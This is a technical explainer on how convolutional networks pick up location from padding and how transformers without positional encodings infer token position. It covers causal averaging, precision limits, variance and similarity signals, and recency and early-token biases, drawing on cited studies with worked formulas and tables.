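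Padding helped a little in the corner and slightly hurt at the centre.

Street scenes from the Cityscapes collection provide a more realistic test. DeepLabv3, a strong segmentation network at the time, reached 74.0 per cent mIoU with zero padding, 73.9 with reflect padding and 69.1 with none. In the outermost 5 per cent of the image, the figures were 72.6, 71.9 and 63.7. Reflect padding did almost as well as zero padding here, although in the small VGG it had carried hardly more location information than no padding. Padding clearly helps, but using zeros rather than reflection adds at most a little near the border. The network may still use location, since the road and sky in street scenes give a good indication of height in the image.

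Zero padding can also hurt performance. In texture recognition, where location should be irrelevant, reflect padding did better than zero padding in all six comparisons. On a set of ground surfaces, for example, ResNet-50 scored 85.0 per cent with reflect padding, 81.7 with zero padding and 76.3 with no padding.

### What survives global pooling

Location information can remain after global average pooling if some feature maps, or channels, respond mainly to one part of the image. For example, if a channel responds only on the left, a high average in that channel means that the object is on the left. The next layer can use this information because it has a separate weight for each channel.

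Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested this by randomly shuffling the channels after pooling. They used the same kind of grid on a black canvas and trained ResNet-18 to predict either which cell held the picture or the picture's class.

| Grid | Location, normal | Location, shuffled | Class, normal | Class, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
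| 5 × 5 | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

They conclude that the order of the channels encodes location but matters little for content. The contrast is partly due to the largest grid having 49 possible locations, while there are always ten classes. On the 3 × 3 grid, which has nine locations, shuffling lowered accuracy by 21 points for location and 9 for class. Location still depends more on the order, but the difference is smaller than in the bottom row. Networks with reflect and replicate padding also located the picture perfectly, so a network trained directly to predict location doesn't need zero padding to succeed.

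The same study also removed channels from the DeepLabv3 network trained on Cityscapes. Islam and colleagues passed each image and its mirror image through the network and ranked the 2,048 channels by how much each channel's average changed between the two. They then set the top-ranked channels to zero and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

| Channels removed | mIoU, highest-ranked channels | mIoU, random channels |
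|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| 500 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

This is better evidence than a probe can give that the networks use location, but the ranking may reflect more than location. Mirroring also reverses the direction that cars and people face, and a lopsided kernel responds to that too. To address this, Islam and colleagues also mirrored the kernels and found a similar pattern. They did not address whether the channels that change most are also the most active, in which case removing them would do more damage whatever they encode. Removing random channels of similar activity would have been a fairer comparison.

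A more selective test, which ranked channels by whether they responded more to pedestrians on the left or on the right, partly answers that objection. Removing the ten most left-leaning channels lowered mIoU on the left half of the image by 0.6 points, while removing the ten most right-leaning ones lowered it by 0.08. The gap widened as more channels were removed. In Faster R-CNN, a pedestrian detector, removing the top 100 location channels raised the overall error score from 30.3 to 34.4, compared with 31.9 for random channels. The effect was smaller in two other detectors. None of these tests shows that the location information came from padding, because a network can also learn from its training data that certain things appear on certain sides.

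Location in the pooled channels seems to contribute little to ordinary classification. Islam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to produce similar pooled averages for two different crops of an image. On CIFAR-100, the share of images that kept the same predicted label after a shift of up to 8 pixels rose from 70.1 to 85.6 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 72.6 per cent, so whatever information the network lost was not necessary for classification.

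### Blind spots in a detector

Location can affect a network's output without serving any purpose. Alsallakh and colleagues began their study because a traffic-light detector found a light in one frame of a video and missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly up or down. The detector uses the feature maps of a small network called MobileNet to score possible objects at 45 × 80 places. It gave a clearly visible light in a certain horizontal band a score of 7 per cent, too low to count as a detection. The score became high again when the researchers shifted the whole image up or down.

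They traced the failure to the thickening border that padding creates in this detector's maps. Even with an all-zero image, the detector gave places near the top higher scores for "background" and lower scores for "traffic light". They then made test images, each with one light in a different place, and the detector missed the light exactly where it fell in the affected band. When they replaced the padding zeros with mirrored pixels, the scores became nearly constant across the image, even before retraining. This is a good causal test because it changes only the border values and keeps the weights fixed.

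After retraining, average precision rose from 49.6 to 57.0 per cent when a detection had to overlap the true box by at least half, and from 3.7 to 8.4 per cent when it had to overlap by three quarters. Alsallakh and colleagues report similar problems in detectors for faces and masks, and in networks that segment images or fill in missing parts. Small objects are most at risk because detecting them depends on a few cells that the padding may already have altered.

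### Image generators

Image generators, unlike classifiers, have to place things such as the sky. *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. One of them, SinGAN, learns from a single photograph and starts from random noise that has the same distribution at every pixel. Without padding, its convolutions give every location the same range of possible outputs. When trained on a photograph of balloons, a SinGAN without padding still produced patches of balloon texture but didn't place the sky and ground correctly.

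StyleGAN2, which generates faces, starts from a learned 4 × 4 grid of values instead of noise, so it has a source of location information besides padding. Xu and colleagues replaced this grid with a single repeated number. The padded generator still produced images with similar structure at the borders, while the unpadded one filled the image with one colour or pattern.

They then measured image quality in three generators with padding, without padding, and with a sinusoidal positional encoding at the input instead of padding. They enlarged the maps before each convolution to avoid the loss of resolution that weakens the segmentation tests. The scores are distances between generated and real images, so lower is better. The rows use different measures and can't be compared with one another.

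| Generator and images | Padding | No padding | No padding, encoding added |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, faces | 5.68 | 6.13 | 5.86 |
| PGGAN, faces | 4.15 | 8.53 | 5.69 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 19.07 | 31.24 | 17.93 |

The last column makes this the most convincing evidence that convolutional networks use location from padding. Supplying location in another way recovered about 60 per cent of the loss from removing the padding in StyleGAN2, 65 per cent in PGGAN, and all of it in DCGAN. It should not have helped if removing the padding had done harm only by disturbing the borders. The loss was small in StyleGAN2 but large in the other two, even though those two also begin with a layer that gives each cell its own values.

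Padding is a poor substitute for a coordinate system because its signal weakens towards the centre of the image. SinGAN's images of a school of fish were well structured near the borders but confused in the middle. Removing the padding from StyleGAN2 made its images more varied but less realistic, so Xu and colleagues suggested that padding restricts diversity by fixing certain structures at the border.

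### Newer networks

VGG and ResNet are more than ten years old, and no one appears to have repeated the position probe on convolutional networks from 2025 or 2026, so the correlations of .742 and .933 are best read as historical measurements. Later work addresses the question less directly.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) describes how padding reveals location in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. A pixel in a noisy image has probability zero of being exactly zero, so any zeros in a network's input patch must come from padding. The theory's ideal network therefore compares a patch near the border only with training patches from matching locations, while it compares an interior patch with training patches from anywhere.

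*Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) tested different kinds of padding in a network that sharpens images. With every kind, the network learned to correct most of the extra error near the border, but zero padding left a slightly higher error overall. This fits the paper's hypothesis that the network uses some of its capacity to compensate for the zeros, though the paper doesn't measure location information.

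Newer designs may also react to shifts for reasons unrelated to padding. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the normalisation layers in ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, are equivariant to shifts by whole pixels but not by fractions of a pixel. If a ConvNeXt's output changes when an object moves slightly, that doesn't necessarily show that the network has detected the object's distance from the edge.

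## How can a transformer count the tokens before it without positional encodings?

Under a causal mask, attention at the tenth token of a text averages over ten tokens, and at the thousandth over a thousand. The average reveals how many numbers went into it if one of them differs from the rest in a known way. Otherwise it normally doesn't, since ten 3s and a thousand 3s both average to 3. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) gives a set of weights that recovers the count this way, which proves that a transformer can do it.

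Researchers had noticed before 2023 that a causally masked transformer can do without positional encodings. The 2023 paper credits Shen and colleagues with observing this in 2018, and Tsai and colleagues with explaining it in 2019 in *Transformer Dissection*. It also cites Irie and colleagues, who found in 2019 that language models without the encodings could perform as well as models with them. The 2023 proof adds a way to compute the position itself in a single layer.

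### Turning an average into a count

The recipe needs one attention head and three dimensions of each token's vector. The text starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, which occurs nowhere else. The first dimension is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the beginning-of-sequence token and 0 for all others. The third starts at 0 and is where the result is stored.

The key matrix reads only the first dimension, so every token has the same key. Whatever the query is, it then gives every token the same score, and softmax turns $t$ equal scores into $t$ weights of $1/t$. The value matrix reads only the second dimension, so the values are 1, 0, 0 and so on. At position $t$ the head outputs

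$$\frac{1}{t}\,(1+0+\dots+0)=\frac{1}{t}.$$

| Position | Values in the prefix | Weight on each | Head's output | After the feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 0 0 0 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 5 |

For the last column, Kazemnejad and colleagues rely on the general fact that a wide enough feed-forward layer can represent any function. With $r$ for ReLU, one function that works for five positions is

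$$1+2\,r(1-x)+4\,r\!\left(\tfrac12-x\right)+6\,r\!\left(\tfrac13-x\right)+8\,r\!\left(\tfrac14-x\right).$$

At $x=1/3$, the first two ReLU terms contribute 4/3 and 2/3, the others are zero, and adding the constant 1 gives 3. Each additional position needs one more term, so a layer built this way for 1,000 positions has 999 hidden units.

### From absolute to relative position

The second theorem in the same paper shows how later layers can turn absolute position into relative position. Once the first layer has stored each token's position, a later head can put the pair $(1,-t)$ into the query of token $t$ and $(i,1)$ into the key of token $i$. Their dot product is $i-t$. The remaining dimensions compare the tokens' content, so the score is a content match minus the distance between them, the same kind of penalty that ALiBi applies explicitly.

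At position 5, the distance part of the score is −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 for tokens 1 to 5. If the content of all five tokens matches equally well, softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.01, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23 and 0.64. At position 105, tokens 101 to 105 get almost the same weights.

The $-t$ term is unnecessary here because it is the same for every key, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. If each key contains its own absolute position, that is enough to give the head a preference for recent tokens.

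A head can also prefer one exact distance. To read the previous token, for example, it could use the score $-(t-1-i)^2$, which is highest at $i=t-1$. Apart from a term that is the same for every key, this equals $2(t-1)\,i-i^2$, so the feed-forward layer has to store $i^2$ as well as $i$. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that this layer can store any function of position. Both theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

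### Why identical tokens give no count

Now remove the beginning-of-sequence token and repeat a single word. Every token starts with the same vector $u$, so every value is the same vector $Vu$. Writing $a_{tj}$ for the weight that token $t$ places on token $j$, the head outputs

$$\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}\,Vu=\Big(\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}\Big)Vu=Vu,$$

because the weights sum to one. The result doesn't depend on $t$. The layer then adds the same output to the same vector at every position, and the feed-forward part applies the same function everywhere, so the vectors that enter the second layer are again identical. The argument repeats for each layer. However deep the network is, its vectors are the same at the first word and the last.

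If all $t$ scores equal $s$, the denominator of the softmax is $t\,e^s$, which grows in proportion to the number of tokens. But when all values are also the same, the numerator grows at the same rate, so the division removes the count. A beginning-of-sequence token prevents this by keeping the numerator at one token's contribution while the denominator grows. Attention that summed values without dividing could count repeated words directly.

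Zero padding doesn't have this limitation, because the padded zeros differ from the pixels even when the pixels are all the same. The causal mask leaves tokens out of the average without putting anything in their place, so the difference has to come from the tokens in the text.

### What can serve as an anchor

A beginning-of-sequence token is a convenient anchor because it appears exactly once in every text. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the instructions at the start of a prompt could also serve as an anchor.

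The anchor doesn't have to come first for this averaging to work. If a marked word occurs only once, at position 20, then the token at each position $t$ from 20 onward receives $1/t$, and earlier tokens receive 0. The output reveals position only if the number of occurrences is known. A head that marked an ordinary word such as "the" would output that word's share of the prefix, which depends on content as well as position. A share of one fifth could mean one occurrence in five words or twenty in a hundred.

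If the text is varied, a two-layer network can also use the first token as an anchor. Suppose all token vectors have length 1, and a head in the first layer averages the vectors of each token and those before it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its average is its own vector and has length 1. Later averages are shorter unless all the vectors in them are the same. The length of the average can therefore mark the first token, and a head in the second layer can attend evenly to all tokens so far and output $1/t$ at position $t$.

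This method fails when a text opens with a repeated word. In "the the cat sat", the first two tokens both receive the mark, and later tokens get $2/t$ instead of $1/t$. If the text is one word repeated throughout, every token receives the mark and the output is always 1, consistent with the proof. Averages over longer prefixes also fluctuate less, which gives a rougher, statistical sign of position without a mark.

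### Position inside the attention scores

The identical-token proof uses only the fact that the weights sum to one. They may otherwise depend on position in any way, so the proof also covers models with ALiBi or rotary encodings, which act only on the scores. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, turned this into a theorem about a clock. The model should output $i/n$ at token $i$ of $n$. If all the tokens are identical, it outputs one number everywhere, while the correct answer runs from $1/n$ to 1. Its largest error is therefore at least

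$$\frac{1-1/n}{2}.$$

With five tokens, the best constant is 0.6, which is off by 0.4 at both ends. As texts get longer, the bound approaches 1/2.

The theorem covers models of any finite depth and width, including those that are given the total length $n$, use different weights for each length, or have negative attention weights. However, it requires that the initial vectors, the value and output matrices and the feed-forward layers don't depend on position. It also excludes special start tokens and unnormalised attention sums. The error bound is for the worst input, so a model could still determine position well on ordinary text.

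A rotary encoding therefore can't replace an anchor. If the input is one word repeated with no start token, a rotary model has no more information about each token's absolute position than a NoPE transformer does.

Including the position in the token vectors removes the obstacle. Furuya and colleagues prove that when each vector includes $i/n$, a single attention block and a single feed-forward network can approximate a broad class of causal functions, using the same weights for every sequence length. The result assumes that inputs change smoothly from one token to the next, as many physical measurements do, but the text embeddings they examined did not. The clock theorem does not need this assumption, because a sequence of identical tokens is already smooth.

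### How finely can it count?

Even with an anchor, neighbouring positions become hard to tell apart later in the sequence. The values $1/t$ and $1/(t+1)$ differ by $1/(t(t+1))$, which shrinks roughly as $1/t^2$.

| Position $t$ | $1/t$ | Difference from the next position | Difference relative to $1/t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.1% |

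The relative difference matters because computers store such numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, keeps eight binary digits, so neighbouring numbers differ by between about 1/256 and 1/128 of their size. The relative difference between $1/t$ and $1/(t+1)$ is $1/(t+1)$, which is smaller than even the smallest of these gaps from $t=256$ onward.

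The first two positions whose values of $1/t$ round to the same bfloat16 number are 190 and 191. All eight positions from 997 to 1,004 share one number. In that range, the stored value gives the position to within about half a per cent, which is enough to distinguish the start of a text from the middle but not one token from the next.

This limit applies to one stored number, and a network could work around it. If ordinary tokens had the value −0.001 instead of 0, the head's output would be $1.001/t-0.001$, which crosses zero at position 1,001. Floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near zero, so positions near 1,001 would have clearly different values, provided the head computed the sum at higher precision before rounding. Several such heads could each cover a different range of positions.

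### Is this as good as an explicit encoding?

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that $1/t$ is a weaker signal than a learned absolute encoding. The learned vectors for positions 999 and 1,000 can differ as much as those for positions 9 and 10. By the thousandth token, however, the values of $1/t$ at neighboring positions differ by only about one millionth. A head that must read the previous token and not the one before it therefore needs weights that multiply this difference by about a million to separate their scores by 1.

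Converting $1/t$ into $t$ first only moves the problem to the feed-forward layer. The function given earlier has to rise by 1 as its input falls from $1/999$ to $1/1000$, which requires a slope of about a million in magnitude. Huang and colleagues also note that this layer needs more hidden units as the maximum length grows. They assume that training favours small weights, and therefore predict that NoPE transformers will often fail on texts longer than those seen in training when the task requires reading a token at a fixed distance.

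They tested the prediction on copying. Each input was a string with no repeated tokens, and the model had to output every token, every second token or every third token. A natural solution is for the model to find its last output token in the input, then output the token one, two or three places after it. The models were trained on strings of up to 50 tokens.

| Task | Position signal | Up to 50 tokens | 51–100 tokens | 101–150 tokens |
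|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | Learned encoding | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Every token | None | 100% | 77.0% | 4.4% |
| Every second token | Learned encoding | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Every second token | None | 99.9% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Every third token | Learned encoding | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Every third token | None | 100% | 11.6% | 0% |

The NoPE transformers did worse on longer strings even though Huang and colleagues searched a much larger range of settings for them, with up to five layers compared with two for the models with learned encodings. These results are consistent with the objection but don't isolate the cause. The NoPE transformers copied almost perfectly within the training lengths, so they had all the information about order that the task required there. The comparison on longer strings also favours the learned encodings because each training example began at a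 random offset. The models with learned encodings had therefore already been trained on the vectors for later positions, whereas a NoPE transformer had never processed such a long prefix.

Kazemnejad and colleagues had found the opposite, that NoPE transformers generalised to longer inputs better than models with absolute encodings. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's fixed sinusoidal encodings and to training that covered only the first positions. They add that two of the study's three copying tasks required only the right number of tokens, which is easier than reproducing the tokens. On the third, neither kind of model generalised to twice the training length.

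### What a NoPE transformer can compute at any length

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, study what such a model can do when its weights and numerical precision are fixed but its input can be arbitrarily long. They treat the model as a device that accepts or rejects strings, and assume that attention sums its terms from left to right in floating-point arithmetic.

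Under these assumptions, if a head adds 1 for each token and stores the running total in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, because 257 needs nine binary digits, one more than bfloat16 holds, and rounds back to 256. The head's output would then be $1/256$ at every later position. A 32-bit floating-point total would stop at 16,777,216.

The general proof works the same way. As the same input repeats, the denominator of the softmax never decreases, and because it has finitely many possible values, it eventually stops changing. From then on, each repetition updates the numerator so that a larger starting value never gives a smaller result. Such an update can't cycle among finitely many values, so the numerator eventually stops changing too. This remains true when layers are stacked, so every model has a number of repetitions after which one more has no effect.

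This rules out parity, the question of whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because the answer changes with every additional 1. It also rules out counting in threes or any other fixed cycle, and more layers, wider layers or more heads don't help. The sets of strings that these models can recognise are called the star-free languages, which one can define by combining, joining and excluding patterns without an operator for unlimited repetition. Examples are the strings that meet the condition "contains at least five 1s" or "the last digit was a 7".

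Nowak and colleagues found narrower classes for more restricted kinds of attention:

| Kind of attention | What the model can remember |
|---|---|
| Only the previous token | A fixed number of the most recent tokens |
| Soft attention that drops any term too small to change the denominator | An irreversible checklist of what has occurred |
| Previous-token layers below layers of that second kind | A checklist of short patterns |
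| Ordinary soft attention | Any star-free property, including the most recent symbol of a given kind |

These upper limits are attainable under what Nowak and colleagues call the free-wiring assumption, that the layers can compute any function between their finite sets of inputs and outputs. A real layer of fixed width may not be able to compute all of these functions. The limits also depend on how the hardware rounds. In ordinary soft attention, a term can be too small to change the denominator but still change the numerator, which is why the last class is larger than the second.

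All of this is consistent with the $1/t$ construction, which assumes exact arithmetic and a fixed maximum length, with a feed-forward layer large enough for that length. Under these assumptions, a transformer can even compute parity. One head outputs $1/t$, another outputs the fraction of 1s in the prefix, and a large enough feed-forward layer can calculate the number of 1s from these two values and check whether it is even.

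At fixed precision, however, an anchor has a limited range. If a beginning-of-sequence token is followed by one word repeated indefinitely, the first tokens can all have different vectors. But the theory of Nowak and colleagues implies that beyond some position every token has the same vector as the one before it, as it would if the text had no start token.

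## What signs of position does causal averaging leave by itself?

The $1/t$ construction needs particular weights and a token that marks the start of the text. An untrained network has only random weights, yet its activations still depend on position, because an average of many varied numbers varies less than an average of a few. The mean of 100 dice rolls is nearly always close to 3.5, while a single roll is often far from it, so a mean of 1 probably came from very few rolls.

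If attention is roughly even, late tokens get smaller averages than early ones, because the causal mask gives them longer prefixes to average over. Neighbouring tokens also get similar averages, because they average over nearly the same vectors.

### Late averages are smaller

In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) calculated how fast the averages shrink in the first layer of a randomly initialised NoPE transformer. The model has vectors of dimension $d=768$, $H=12$ attention heads and weights with standard deviation $\sigma=0.02$. Its inputs are random vectors instead of text. All the quantities have mean zero, so their variance is their average squared size.

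The layer begins with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, so the entries have variance 1. Each entry of a query, key or value is a sum of $d$ of these entries, each multiplied by a random weight, so its variance is $d\sigma^2$, or about 0.31.

In the next lemma, Chi and colleagues give the variance of the scaled attention scores as $d^2\sigma^4/H$, or 0.0079. This appears to be too small by a factor of $H$. A score sums $d/H$ products, each with variance $(d\sigma^2)^2$, and the scaling divides the total variance by $d/H$, which leaves $d^2\sigma^4$, or 0.094. With this larger variance, a token whose score is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.36 times the typical weight, so the conclusion that attention is fairly even still holds.

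If attention is exactly even, the head at position $m$ averages $m$ independent values. Their sum has variance $m\,d\sigma^2$, and dividing by $m$ divides the variance by $m^2$, which gives $d\sigma^2/m$. The output matrix multiplies this by another $d\sigma^2$, so each entry of the attention output has variance

$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}.$$

Unlike the $1/t$ construction, this signal doesn't need an anchor, but it does need the causal mask and tokens that differ. In a model such as BERT, where every token attends to the whole text of length $L$, the variance is $d^2\sigma^4/L$ at every position.

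### What layer normalisation removes

The layer adds its attention output to the token's own vector, whose entries have variance $\sigma^2=0.0004$. The next layer normalisation rescales the sum to variance 1 at every position. This erases differences in overall size but preserves the proportions of the two parts, which still carry the positional signal.

| Position $m$ | Variance of attention output | Variance of the sum | Share from attention |
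|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0944 | 0.0948 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.0094 | 0.0098 | 95.9% |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | 70.2% |
| 512 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 31.5% |

A later layer can detect these proportions because a network's random weights are fixed once someone has drawn them. By chance, some entries of the vector receive more from attention than others do. Suppose an entry receives variance $c/m$ from attention, where $c$ averages $d^2\sigma^4$ over all entries. After normalisation its variance is

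$$\frac{m\sigma^2+c}{m\sigma^2+d^2\sigma^4}.$$

If $c$ is 10 per cent above average, the fraction equals 1.10 at position 1, 1.07 at position 100 and 1.03 at position 512. A probe can therefore estimate position by comparing entries with high $c$ to entries with low $c$. If every entry had the same $c$, the fraction would be 1 everywhere.

Chi and colleagues tested for the signal by training a two-layer probe to predict position from frozen random networks with up to 12 layers. They gave the networks random vectors, so the probe couldn't use the meaning or usual order of words. The probe's average error was below 128, the error from always guessing the middle of the 512 positions, and it fell as the network got deeper. They suggest that shallow networks are harder to probe because most of the variances in the first layer are tiny. They also expect late positions in very long texts to be hard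 to infer, because $1/m$ barely changes there.

### Neighbouring averages are similar

Zuo and colleagues proposed that position information lies in how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another. They measured similarity with the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

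With even attention, the cosine has a simple formula. Let the token vectors have length 1 and be independent, so that in a space of many dimensions they are almost perpendicular. Take the average of the first $i$ vectors and the average of the first $j$, with $j$ no larger than $i$. They share $j$ vectors, and each shared vector contributes $\frac1i\cdot\frac1j$ to the dot product, which is therefore $1/i$. The lengths of the averages are $1/\sqrt{i}$ and $1/\sqrt{j}$, so

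$$\cos=\frac{1/i}{(1/\sqrt{i})(1/\sqrt{j})}=\sqrt{\frac{j}{i}}.$$

| Later token $i$ | Earlier token $j$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.949 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.316 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.707 |

Token 10 is far more similar to its neighbour than to a token nine places away. For token 1,000, the cosine with token 990 is only 0.0045 lower than the cosine with token 999, which is about the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers just below 1. Like the variance, the cosine gives much finer information about order near the start of a text.

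The cosine depends on the ratio of the two positions rather than the distance between them, so tokens 5 and 10 are as similar as tokens 500 and 1,000. A relative encoding such as ALiBi, by contrast, treats a gap of five tokens the same way throughout the text.

To measure the pattern in real networks, Zuo and colleagues took each token in turn and compared all pairs of positions up to and including it. Their score is the proportion of pairs in which the nearer position's vector has the higher cosine similarity with that token's vector. A random arrangement scores about 0.5. They used six-layer NoPE transformers with 10.6 million parameters and short inputs of digits and symbols, such as sums or numbers to reverse. In untrained models, the token embeddings scored between 0.47 and 0.49 and every later layer scored at least 0.97, so one layer of causal attention was enough to produce the pattern.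 Models without a causal mask didn't show it.

The pattern depends on fairly even attention. When Zuo and colleagues drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.02, the first-layer score fell from 0.97 to 0.55. Making the weights ten times larger multiplies the variance of the attention scores by 10,000, so each token attends mostly to a few others, and neighbouring tokens may attend to different ones. Chi and colleagues found that variance still decreased with position at 0.2, although it no longer matched their formula closely. The two groups used different models, but shrinking variance may depend less on even attention than neighbour similarity does.

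### How similarity becomes a preference for recent tokens

An attention score is a dot product, so unlike a cosine, it depends on the lengths of the vectors. The average at position $i$ has the same dot product, $1/i$, with every earlier average, so if attention compared the averages directly, all the earlier tokens would get the same score. Later averages are shorter, so dividing each average by its length increases the scores of later tokens more. Normalisation therefore replaces length as a sign of position with a recency bias, meaning higher similarity or attention between tokens that are close together.

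*LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a layer with no learned weights, where each vector serves as its own query, key and value. The first version of the proof, from September 2025, scales every vector to length 1 and assumes that any two different tokens have the same cosine $\alpha$. Each token then gives every earlier token the same weight and itself a larger one.

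After this layer, the dot product of token $i$'s output with any earlier output is a number $g(i)$ that doesn't depend on which earlier token it is. Writing $h$ for the length of an output, the score in the second layer is

$$\frac{g(i)}{h(i)\,h(j)}.$$

Kim and colleagues show that $h(j)$ decreases as $j$ increases, so nearer keys get higher scores. With $\alpha=0$ and no residual connection, token 10 has scores of 0.25, 0.49 and 0.67 with tokens 1, 5 and 9, compared with cosines of 0.32, 0.71 and 0.95 under even attention. The scores show a weaker bias than the cosines because each token partly keeps its own vector. The proof also covers layers with a residual connection.

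The version published in 2026 uses layer normalisation as transformers apply it, which gives vectors a length of about $\sqrt d$. This makes the theoretical bias tiny when tokens are independent. With $d=64$, a token's score with itself is 8 and its score with any other token is about 0, so its attention weight on itself is $e^8$, or about 2,981, times its weight on any other token, and the output is almost the same as the input. By the paper's formula, token 10's second-layer score rises only from 0.00268 with token 1 to 0.00269 with token 9.

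They simulated this with 10 random vectors of dimension 64, repeated 100,000 times. Contrary to their expectations, the scores between different tokens were nearly uniform. A clear recency bias appeared only when the vectors shared a component, which gave each pair a cosine of 0.5. The embeddings in trained language models typically point in similar directions too. The shared component raises the scores between different tokens to 4, so each token gives itself only about 55 times as much weight as each of the others. Token 10's second-layer score then rises from about 4.36 with token 1 to 4.64 with token 9, which gives token 9 a third more weight. A residual connection weakened the bias in the simulation because it adds back each token's own vector.

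The proof also assumes that each vector is its own query and key. But in an untrained transformer, the query and key matrices are random and unrelated, so two similar vectors don't get a high score. A head can turn neighbour similarity into a recency bias only if training makes its query and key matrices compare corresponding features. The proof leaves out feed-forward layers too, so it doesn't predict what a full trained model will do with the bias.

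### Repeated averaging favours early tokens

A recency bias in the scores doesn't mean that recent tokens contribute most to the output. If two layers of even attention follow each other without residual connections, the second layer averages vectors that are already averages. For four tokens $x_1$ to $x_4$, the result at token 4 is

$$\frac14\left(x_1+\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3}{3}+\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}{4}\right).$$

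The first token contributes 52 per cent of the average of the first four running averages, the second 27, the third 15 and the fourth 6. The first token contributes most because it is in all four running averages.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extends this calculation to any number of layers. In a long text, the influence on the last token of a token a fraction $x$ of the way through is proportional, after $H$ layers, to

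$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}.$$

After one layer of causal averaging, every token has equal influence on the output at the last position, but with two or more layers, influence grows without limit towards the start of the sequence. Residual connections add a separate peak at the last token, because its own vector can pass through every layer without being averaged, so the curve of influence against position is U-shaped.

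Chowdhury compared this theory with an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and 2,048 input tokens, measuring how much the final vector of the last token changed when each input changed. The rank correlation between theory and measurement was 0.99. The pretrained version of the model had the same broad U shape, with sharp spikes added. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes appeared at the joins, so the pretrained model had learned to respond to changes of content. Its U shape is harder to attribute to the architecture alone, since training could produce a similar curve because recent words help to predict the next one.

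In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) point out that Kim and colleagues' result concerns only the order of the scores in the second layer. Herasimchyk's group instead traces the influence of tokens through all the layers. Causal masking shifts this influence towards early tokens, while strong residual connections keep it near recent ones. A model can therefore have heads that attend more to nearby tokens and still depend heavily on the start of the text.

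### Which signals survive training?

Chi and colleagues examined a NoPE transformer with 162 million parameters after training it on web pages. In the lowest layer, attention was still close to even, and the variance decreased with position much as in the theory. The higher layers departed from both patterns. The researchers suggest that these layers rely more on meaning than on position.

Zuo and colleagues compared variance and neighbour similarity in the same trained models, one for each of four tasks: addition, reversing a number, finding a digit and identifying how a list had been reordered. They scored the variance by how consistently it put the tokens in order. The averages over the four tasks are:

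| Layer | Neighbour similarity | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Similarity remains a better sign of position than variance overall, especially in the last layer, where variance scores close to the chance level of 0.5. But variance scores higher in the first layer, and in five of the six layers of the digit-finding model. Both measures tend to weaken in the later layers, perhaps because the model no longer needs the position information there. These were small models with inputs of about 20 tokens, so the differences may not carry over to long texts.

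Zuo and colleagues also trained probes to predict a token's position from its raw vector, from that vector's variance alone, or from its cosine with the last token's vector. The cosine worked best in almost every layer, but the comparison favours it somewhat because every input had 32 tokens. Under even attention, token $j$'s cosine with the last token is $\sqrt{j/32}$, which gives its absolute position. If the lengths had varied, the cosine would have given only the token's position as a fraction of the length.

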